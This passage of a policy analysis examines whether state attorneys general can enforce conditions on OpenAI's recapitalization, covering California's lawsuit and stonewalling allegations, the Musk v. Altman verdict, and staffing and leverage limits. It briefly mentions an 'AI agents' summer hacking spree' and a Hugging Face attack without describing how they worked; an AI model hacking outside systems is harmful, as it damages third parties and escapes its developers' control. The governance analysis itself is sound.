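Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the California Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. The office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, a small amount of public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

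OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. A company that expects a lawsuit also has legitimate reasons to be careful about what it hands over.

If the accusation is true, it also bears on the conditions. Paragraph 18 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to ensure that Bonta's office gets timely information about its operations when they meet. Not For Private Gain presumed in September that OpenAI was complying. The requirement covers meetings and doesn't expressly cover subpoenas, but a company that withheld the details of dozens of incidents would be complying only in a very narrow sense.

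### Musk's lawsuit

Musk came closer than any other private person to getting a court to rule on the restructuring. The *Second Amended Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2025) lists Altman, Brockman and many OpenAI entities among the defendants, and its claims include breach of an express contract and of one implied by the parties' conduct. At the trial, Musk accused Altman of "stealing a charity". He claimed he had funded OpenAI because of promises that it would remain a nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman had restructured it for their own gain. Altman and OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted to control it himself.

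The jury took less than two hours to decide for OpenAI in May 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern legal expert on jury ruling in OpenAI’s favor* reports that the court dismissed the case because Musk had waited too long to sue. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI broke its promises or whether the recapitalization served the mission. On appeal, Musk would have to overturn the finding on timing before he could get a ruling on either question. The verdict doesn't protect OpenAI from the attorneys general, who weren't suing and have their own powers.

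Few other people could bring a case like Musk's. He had given OpenAI a lot of money and claimed to have received promises in return, so he had a personal claim to sue over. The Foundation's other beneficiaries share only humanity's general interest in AGI, which the law leaves to the attorneys general to protect. The Foundation could sue the company for breaking its certificate or ignoring the committee, but that would take six votes on a board where nine of the eleven directors also run the company.

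Still, the public has learned more about nonprofit control from the trial than from the conditions. Kolter's account of the committee's requests, Taylor's description of the Foundation as a grantmaker and the two-thirds rule for dismissing Altman all became public through the case. Monica Llorente, who teaches corporate law at Northwestern, thinks public benefit corporations are less transparent and accountable than ordinary companies, and that Musk may have unintentionally improved matters.

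### Are the attorneys general a strong enough check?

The case for relying on public officials rests on their record and their legal powers. OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control while Jennings and Bonta were reviewing the plan, and no other outsider had comparable influence. They can demand documents before suing, and they can sue without showing that OpenAI harmed them personally. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which is fast for a government.

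The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, and the House Oversight Committee has opened its own investigation. But federal officials aren't responsible for the conditions, so probably nobody will enforce them if Bonta and Jennings don't.

The biggest weakness is that the attorneys general depend on OpenAI for information, so they can usually punish a failure only after it happens. The conditions don't require OpenAI to report safety incidents to them. Senior people from the company have had to be available to Bonta's office every quarter since the recapitalization. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble in May 2026, but nothing suggests that the company told Bonta before Hugging Face made the attack public.

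The attorneys general are also short of staff. Jennings needed an outside law firm and an investment bank to review the recapitalization. Eight staff lawyers are listed under Bonta's name on the November complaint, against a company that raised $122 billion in one round. The Foundation has to pay for California's experts only when they review transactions that require 21 days' notice, so the state would have to pay for an engineer to examine how OpenAI tests its models.

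It is harder to judge whether the officials are willing to enforce the conditions. California has a financial interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, and the memorandum begins with several paragraphs on the jobs, tax revenue and other economic benefits that the company brings to the state, estimated at over a billion dollars a year. The lawsuit removes most of the doubt that critics could reasonably have had in 2025 about whether Bonta would ever take such a company to court, but Delaware hasn't faced a similar test in public.

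The attorneys general also have less leverage than they had in 2025, when OpenAI could lose billions of dollars in investment if they delayed its deal. The planned share listing restores some of that leverage, because OpenAI would have to tell investors about a serious lawsuit by its home state and would want to settle it before listing. A settlement would be a good opportunity to add what the memorandum lacks, particularly prompt reports of safety incidents, money for technical experts and penalties for breaking a condition.

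Bonta may be able to publish at least part of the contract that defines the committee's approval right, even before a settlement. OpenAI was supposed to send it to him, and the memorandum contains no confidentiality clause. Other laws may protect parts of the contract, but publishing the rest could let people outside OpenAI check whether the committee has the power to stop a dangerous test.
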